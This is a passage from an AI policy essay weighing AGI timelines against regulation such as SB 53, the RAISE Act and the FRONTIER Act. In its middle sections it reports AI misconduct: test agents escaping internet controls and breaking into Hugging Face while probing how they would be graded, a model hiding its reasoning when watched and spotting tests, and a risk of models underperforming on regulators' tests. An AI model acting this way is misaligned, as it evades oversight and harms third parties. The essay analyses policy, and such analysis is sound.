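Thompson concluded that the economy so far looked as it would if AI were a normal general-purpose technology. This is some evidence that AI's effects are spreading slowly, but it cannot show that AI will remain a normal technology. *AI 2027* also predicts a fairly ordinary economy until AI comes close to AGI, so figures like these are consistent with both views.

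Slow adoption also gives no protection against harms that don't depend on widespread adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can use AI to cause damage without first reorganising a company. An AI developer can also use its own models to speed up its research without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt AI, as METR found Anthropic was doing.

### What the two sides agreed on

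In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another *AI 2027* author. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, because they think building strong AGI will require slow feedback from the real world.

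The five agreed on several policies despite this difference. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. They thought no current AI should control critical systems by itself. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, since nobody outside a company could oversee rapid progress they didn't know about.

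This agreement matters more for regulation than either side's forecast, because it lets sceptics about near-term AGI support some early rules without changing their timelines. The statement also shows how hard it is to forecast even a few years ahead. It predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical results of 2026 make that prediction look too cautious, although they are proofs rather than laboratory discoveries.

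### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects both early and late regulation. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that social media companies arguably neglected safety when they designed the algorithms that choose what users see, and that regulators were slow to respond. Waiting for more knowledge allowed the industry to grow, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms caused.

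Of the two problems in Collingridge's dilemma, people who want to wait emphasise the ignorance, and people who want to act early emphasise the loss of control. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply a similar idea to AI. They think governments should avoid heavy rules for now but start building the ability now to regulate well later, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. If this work begins only when the risks are unmistakable, they argue, the best time to act will probably have passed.

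They expect this approach to cost taxpayers some money but to place only negligible burdens on companies. Those burdens may be larger than they expect, since reporting rules and mandatory tests take up a company's time. An agency that can quickly change its own rules is also an attractive target for the political capture that worries Howard. A government could limit that danger by giving the agency power to collect information before giving it power to forbid anything.

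### Whether there will be an alarm

Anyone who proposes to wait for a clear sign assumes that one will come and that people will recognise it. Yudkowsky disputed this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where someone was filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored the smoke.

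Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm's main use is to let everyone know that everyone else has heard it, rather than to tell them there is a fire. Nobody then feels foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Each new ability would impress some people while others explained it away, and experts would still disagree shortly before AGI arrived.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan confirmed that he assumes a clear sign will appear before it is too late. He thought that if none appeared, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough beforehand.

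His view requires knowing how long it is safe to wait, as astronomers did with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 they gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the risk that an AI acting against its developers' intentions causes a catastrophe. They call that risk "speculative" because it may be zero, and research may be able to show whether it is. But waiting to learn more about YR4 was sensible because astronomers knew the possible date of impact and had years to look, and nobody has a comparable date for AGI.

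AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against giving speculative risks a lower priority and against delaying preparation until a risk is immediate. Paul Christiano, quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), doubts that current methods of assessing risk are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. If he is right, a government that waits for clearer signs could miss them.

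### Distance and lead time

Whether AGI is "far" also depends on the lead time of protective measures, meaning the time from the first proposal to the day the measure works. A measure that takes twelve years would come too late if AGI arrived in ten, but one that takes six months would be ready well before AGI even if AGI were only three years away.

A simple calculation shows what follows. Suppose a measure takes four years to work, and a government starts on it only when a clear sign appears. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives within four years of that sign. In that share of cases the measure comes too late, whereas a government that had started four years earlier would have it ready. If H is the harm that the measure would prevent and C is the cost of adopting it early, then acting early is better when

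p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

The table sets H at 100 and compares three invented costs. Waiting then loses 2, 10 or 40 on average, depending on p.

| Cost of acting early | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 40% | Answer flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a light duty to report) | Act early | Act early | Act early | 1% |
| 5 (compulsory testing) | Wait | Act early | Act early | 5% |
| 20 (licences that slow the industry) | Wait | Wait | Act early | 20% |

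Even someone who thinks p is only 2% should therefore accept the cheapest measure, and someone who thinks it is 10% should still reject the most expensive. Published forecasts of AGI span this range, so people who agree about the costs can disagree about whether to accept the measure in the middle row.

The calculation assumes that an early rule works as well as a late one, but people who want to wait disagree. If an early rule has only an even chance of fitting the system that eventually arrives, its expected benefit is halved and the answers change at 2%, 10% and 40% instead. Howard's objection is more damaging because he thinks licensing would make powerful AI more dangerous. If he is right, no value of p could justify licensing, since it would do harm in the cases where it should help.

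A high chance of AGI in the next few years is also a poor argument for slow measures, which could come too late even if they started today. Shortening the lead time helps more. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over four years is about 2.6% over one year. In the case shown in the middle row of the table, a government that had already hired experts and drafted rules, and needed only a year to put them into effect, could wait for better evidence.

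Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no such record for AGI, and personal estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. The harms and costs are just as uncertain. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

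They are right that a government cannot use the table to decide what to do about licences, since C, H and p are all guesses. But a government that refuses to estimate p still has to decide, and waiting is reasonable only if p is below some level. The calculation is most useful for cheap measures, because these are worth taking under a wide range of guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor already support most of these measures, for their own reasons.

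### Whether worry about AGI crowds out present harms

Acting early could also distract from other AI issues. After Alexander criticised Acemoglu's article in 2021, some readers defended the article by arguing that the public has limited interest in AI, so any attention given to superintelligence is taken from unemployment or autonomous weapons.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* that people hardly ever reason this way about other subjects. Nobody says we should stop worrying about police brutality in order to worry about police who fake evidence. Concern about one kind of police abuse probably increases concern about the other, which makes them complements in economic terms. Concerns about unrelated subjects mostly don't affect each other. The objection works only if present and future AI risks are substitutes,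 so that more interest in one reduces interest in the other, and he could think of almost no other pair like that.

He thought the objection made more sense when applied to money, but that it was still wrong. Funding for research on long-term AI risk came from donors who wanted to prevent human extinction. If they lost interest in AI, they would probably spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, not on addressing biased algorithms.

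Events in 2026 gave some support to Alexander's view of public attention. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun describes how popular anger about data centres merged that summer with fear of uncontrolled AI agents, and each strengthened the other. His reply is weaker for legislation, because a parliament has limited time and committee staff, and a long fight over AGI can delay a bill about deepfakes. That is a reason to choose rules that deal with both, such as incident reporting, rather than to neglect present harms until the debate over AGI is settled. The legal review site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restraint does not extend to laws about harms AI already causes.

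### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 looked like the sign people had been waiting for. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no person had told them to. Hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how OpenAI would grade them.

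Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it on 16 July. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, did not detect suspicious activity until three days later, on 19 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

After the incident, Representative Greg Casar called for compulsory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, as Geo News reported in *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed that the industry slow down, starting with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually an international arrangement that included China. Alberto reports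 in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but that President Trump refused and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

People also disagreed about what the incident meant. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a company that makes AI security agents, told Geo News that his own agents already produced similar results without the latest models. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan was not persuaded that AI threatens humanity's existence and compared that risk to an alien landing.

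There were signs before the Hugging Face break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had published a report in May on 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, some of which involved escapes from test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several earlier signs itself and failed to act on them. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the break-in was new and discusses why it attracted so much attention. Sun's account suggests that this was partly because the public was already angry about data centres, which is not evidence of how dangerous the agents were.

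In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a company releases a model. Those dangers are also a problem for Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because only its use causes harm. He could answer that a test is a kind of use, but a law about customers' use of AI would not have covered this test.

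Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the incident supports their belief that warnings will come before serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, did relatively little damage, and provoked a fierce public reaction. The two researchers now want urgent work on controlling agents and laws that make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

On balance, the break-in was a clear sign that companies cannot yet reliably contain their own agents. Legislators who wanted to see that kind of harm before acting have now seen it. The break-in was not a clear sign that AGI is near, because an agent can be very good at hacking and still be unable to run a café. Narayanan was right that a warning could come before a disaster, and Yudkowsky was right that people would not agree on what it meant. Later failures may not be visible, since more capable agents may become better at hiding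 them.

### Commitments with a trigger

A middle course is to agree now on what to do if AI reaches a stated level. Such a conditional commitment names a capability, a way to measure it, and an action that must follow. For example, a company might promise that if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help, it will not release the model until outside experts have approved its security. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away can accept a commitment tied to AGI without giving up much, because they don't expect it to take effect for decades.

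The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* tries to define the signs in advance with five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests, while level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. These levels are hard to separate. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a test but damaged a real company.

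Companies do sometimes stop when a model alarms them. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. But Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A commitment to stop when tests find danger offers little protection if the tests are unreliable. OpenAI's safety framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, so one careless company could weaken the commitments of the rest. A law that applied to all of them would remove that excuse, at least within one country.

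Even an accurate measurement can come too late. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, or ten thousandfold in four years. A government might want a safeguard in place before the horizon reaches a work year, or about 2,000 hours. If the safeguard takes a year to put into effect, the horizon that triggers it has to be about 200 hours, which no public model has reached. If it takes four years, the trigger has to be about 12 minutes, which the best models had passed before March 2025. Any delay in testing or publishing the results lowers the required trigger further. On that trend, conditional commitments can work for measures a government can activate within months, but the slow preparation behind them has to begin before any trigger is reached.

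## Which rules depend on general intelligence being near

A duty to report accidents and a ban on training larger models are both AI regulations, but supporting the ban requires believing much more about the future. The argument that AGI is far off may therefore justify rejecting the ban but not the reporting duty. To test each rule, we can ask whether its benefits would still outweigh its drawbacks if AGI did not arrive until about 2056.

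Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want any measure adopted now to have few downsides, or to bring clear benefits, even if AI turns out not to automate AI research. The measures that passed include giving the government a better view of what AI companies are doing.

### Sorting the rules

| Kind of rule | Example | Is it still justified if AGI is 30 years away? |
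|---|---|---|
| Rules on present uses and harms | Limits on AI in hiring | Yes, entirely |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | A published safety plan | Yes |
| Outside testing | Independent checks for hacking ability | Mostly |
| Power to block a model | An emergency order | Yes, if limited to imminent harm |
| Licensing developers | A permit to train a large model | Hardly |
| Slowing or pausing development | A cap on computing power for AI research | Hardly |

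Rules on present uses of AI do not depend on AGI being near. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin separates them from rules on developing more capable systems and accepts that they can work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar distinction in December 2017, when he argued that AI was too limited to need special control. He wrote that people who fear killer drones should ban what the drones do, because engineers could build them without AI. He also challenged supporters of wider controls to name one person who would have to behave differently. That was a fair demand in 2017, but recent bills contain specific duties and deadlines that satisfy it.

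Disclosure and testing are worth having even without AGI because AI can already help with serious cyberattacks. Testing costs more than disclosure, and its value depends on the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which a federal agency must evaluate each leading model before release but cannot block it. If the agency misses a deadline, the developer may go ahead, so an agency with too few staff would not hold developers back.

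Someone who expects AGI in 2056 could want a law on blocking dangerous models simply to limit the US government's power, because the government already blocks models without a dedicated law. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because there was a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the demand to fix this was impossible to meet, because a model that can repair insecure code can also reveal the flaws in it. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) reported that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

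Licensing is harder to defend if AGI is distant. It burdens every large project, including harmless ones, and a government with 30 years to prepare could start with disclosure rules and add licences if incidents showed they were needed. A pause is even harder to defend in that case, because a one-year pause gives society 50% more time to prepare if AGI is two years away, but only about 3% more if it is 30 years away.

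### SB 1047 and its opponents

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, combined several of these measures. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

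Three prominent AI researchers opposed the bill, but only Yann LeCun relied mainly on the argument that general intelligence was far off. He said that rules on AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk, and that most researchers considered the idea of such a risk nonsense or at least premature. Andrew Ng objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. He argued that an electric motor can power a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody holds the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that developers would stop sharing models openly if they were liable for what others did with them, and that universities would suffer most.

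LeCun's objection applies to the bill's supporters who feared superintelligence. It applies less to the bill's text, which defined critical harm by casualties and cost, without reference to a model's intelligence. By late 2026 AI was far better at hacking than it had been in 2024, even though most definitions of AGI remained unmet. Ng's and Li's objections would be just as strong if AGI were a year away.

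Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, including Li, who had opposed the bill. The group helped design the next law through its final report in June 2025, which recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU

Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the disclosure rules and dropped the ban on releasing risky models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill required large developers to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and share internal assessments with the state in confidence. Anthropic supported it, saying that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". That argument relies on short timelines, but someone who rejects it can still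 think that companies should report serious accidents.

New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to SB 53, then signed it in December. The signed law requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. In both states, the duties that survived depend least on when AGI arrives.

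The EU AI Act mostly regulates uses, so Koonin groups it with rules on deployment. But it also requires all developers of general-purpose models to document each model and summarise its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT made the gap obvious.

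| Rule | Proposed | Main duties begin | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 4 years 3 months |
| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Never (vetoed) | – |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

SB 53 passed quickly partly because California had already debated SB 1047. Counting from the earlier bill, the state took almost two years. The EU's rules on present uses have been slower to take effect than its rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards were not ready.

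It can also take years after a law passes to settle what it requires. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. Even a modest rule can therefore take longer to put into effect than AGI takes to arrive in some forecasts.

### The main bill in Congress

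Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced models. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and have revenue above $50 million would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those that have spent $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire an independent evaluator that can see unredacted records at any time.

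The bill licenses the evaluators but not the developers, so a company needs no permit to train or release a model. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, though the secretary can renew a final order after a new finding. The company can challenge an order in court. No other federal official can restrict a model on these grounds.

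The definition of catastrophic risk in the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not depend on AGI being near. The Act defines it as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Evaluators must judge whether a company has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, so they will have to guess at the kind of probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

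The bill also lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, companies will be able to build equally capable models below the threshold and have no obligations under the bill. Sceptics who worry about burdens on small developers will like this, but it is a weakness if models below the threshold gain dangerous abilities.

The bill gives companies a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and begin audits. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a House vote in December. Even if the bill had become law that month, those duties would have started at the end of 2027, about half a year before Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder.

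### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing legislators its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that it uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But under this draft the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

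Critics attacked Anthropic's draft bill at once. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused the company of using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to remove important state laws in exchange for disclosure rules with little enforcement, though he hadn't yet read the full bill. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to stop a model. Bullock thought both changes might have been made because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse those powers. The June shutdown gave Anthropic reason to fear this, but the company also had an obvious interest in weak enforcement.

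Anthropic's chief executive had warned in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. So a company with some of the shortest timelines in the industry was promoting a weaker bill than one already before Congress. Views on timelines do not reliably predict which rules people support, because people also disagree about how much to trust the government.

### Attempts to override state laws

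The longest-running federal dispute is over whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. By then, before any court had ruled, Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one.

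The White House also opposed a Republican bill in Utah that closely resembled SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting senator in a primary and plans to try again.

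The original FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the override could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz feared that nobody could enforce the bill if the responsible official lost interest. This is slightly overstated, because state attorneys general could opt in and sue for penalties, though they would still depend on that official for the detailed standards. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

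Timelines affect how much harm a federal override of state AI laws could do. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In 2025, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* had proposed a similar three-year limit on certain state laws, together with federal disclosure rules, to give the country time to think. Three years is a short delay if AGI is 30 years away, but Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that it is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow a thousandfold in three years.

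### A promise and a hearing

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

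In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the commitment a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. The commitment is voluntary, so a company that breaks it would face embarrassment but no fine. It shows that the White House and the leading companies see some value in outside audits. They disagree with supporters of the FRONTIER Act about whether the law should require these audits.

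The next day, Kokotajlo, a leading forecaster of early AGI, testified before the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project. The podcast host Liron Shapira lists Senate testimony on the same date by Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, about incidents involving AI agents. A senator who distrusts forecasts could act on the incidents alone.

### Proposals to slow development

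In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. A few days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier* on behalf of the AI Futures Project. It sets out four tentative options for controlling the pace of this development within the United States.

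The simplest of these rules is a temporary pause on training. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which would leave none for training new ones.

The next option lets some research continue. A company might have to use 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then also help its competitors.

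Another approach is to limit which AI models companies may use for AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Lifland and colleagues suggest that sceptics might accept this, since it would have little effect unless AI research were accelerating rapidly. This is only partly right, because with METR's horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest one can. Companies would notice that loss today even if AGI were decades away, unless progress had already slowed.

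The most ambitious option would limit risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors. In the authors' illustration, developing AI at full speed after Automated Coder carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Regulation reduces this to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies over about 17 months. The authors admit that this is an enormous risk to allow, given that US aviation rules permit a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

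These proposals assume short timelines. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive slowing of AI development should begin around the Automated Coder milestone, and their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin now, but all of them favour a moderate trial so that the government can learn how to slow development. If Automated Coder were 25 years away, even the trial would be hard to justify.

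Aguirre's earlier proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), depends even more on the forecast. It would cap the computation used to train and run AI, and make developers of the most autonomous and general systems strictly liable for harm. Aguirre wrote that the vast majority of experts no longer thought it tenable that AGI was decades away. A year later, the median forecast among experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was 2050, which contradicts his claim.

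### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models. They conclude that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. This requires the government to measure China's progress accurately and react within months. By their estimate, slowing down alone would gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain much more time.

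Fist and colleagues concede other weaknesses. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests that regulators use. Fixed shares of computing power would gain most of the extra time early, when it is least valuable. Risk estimates are subjective, so a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. They are also unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm that badly designed rules could do. They would prepare now, and slow the riskiest research only if AI passed a threshold the government had set in advance.

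Support for slower development has nonetheless reached people in power. On 30 November Amodei published ideas for a law that go well beyond Anthropic's October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his proposals include government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait is a much milder version of the nine-month rule. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do this.

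California may act first. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes recommendations that Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, made in late 2026. They would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, put independent evaluators in every major AI company, and cap the computing power a company devotes to AI doing AI research. Wiblin thinks AI could begin to take over its own development as soon as the summer of 2027, so he wants the rules in place within nine months. SB 53 required much less and took a year, but Democrats hold more than two thirds of both houses, enough to make a law take effect immediately.

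### Where agreement ends

People with very different timelines now support disclosure, incident reports and outside audits. Saxena quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, who says that both large developers and safety advocates favour them. At the panel on 1 December, Fiefia, a technology lobbyist and a privacy campaigner all agreed that AI needs more oversight. The same report can serve people who want to catch the first signs of an intelligence explosion and people who want to know when an agent breaks into a company.

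They disagree more about power than about information. Some would trust an official to suspend a model, others only a judge, and others nobody. Industry wants one national rulebook, while many states want to keep their own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Trump can still veto any bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks both parties would probably back tighter chip export controls and rules against the theft of AI models. He also sees signs, though less certain ones, that both would back whistleblower protection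 and incident reporting.

Forecasts matter most in the dispute over pace. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Someone who expects AGI in 2056 can accept these requirements because they impose little burden and would show whether the forecast was wrong. A cap on the same research would give up progress now to prevent something that person doesn't expect for decades.
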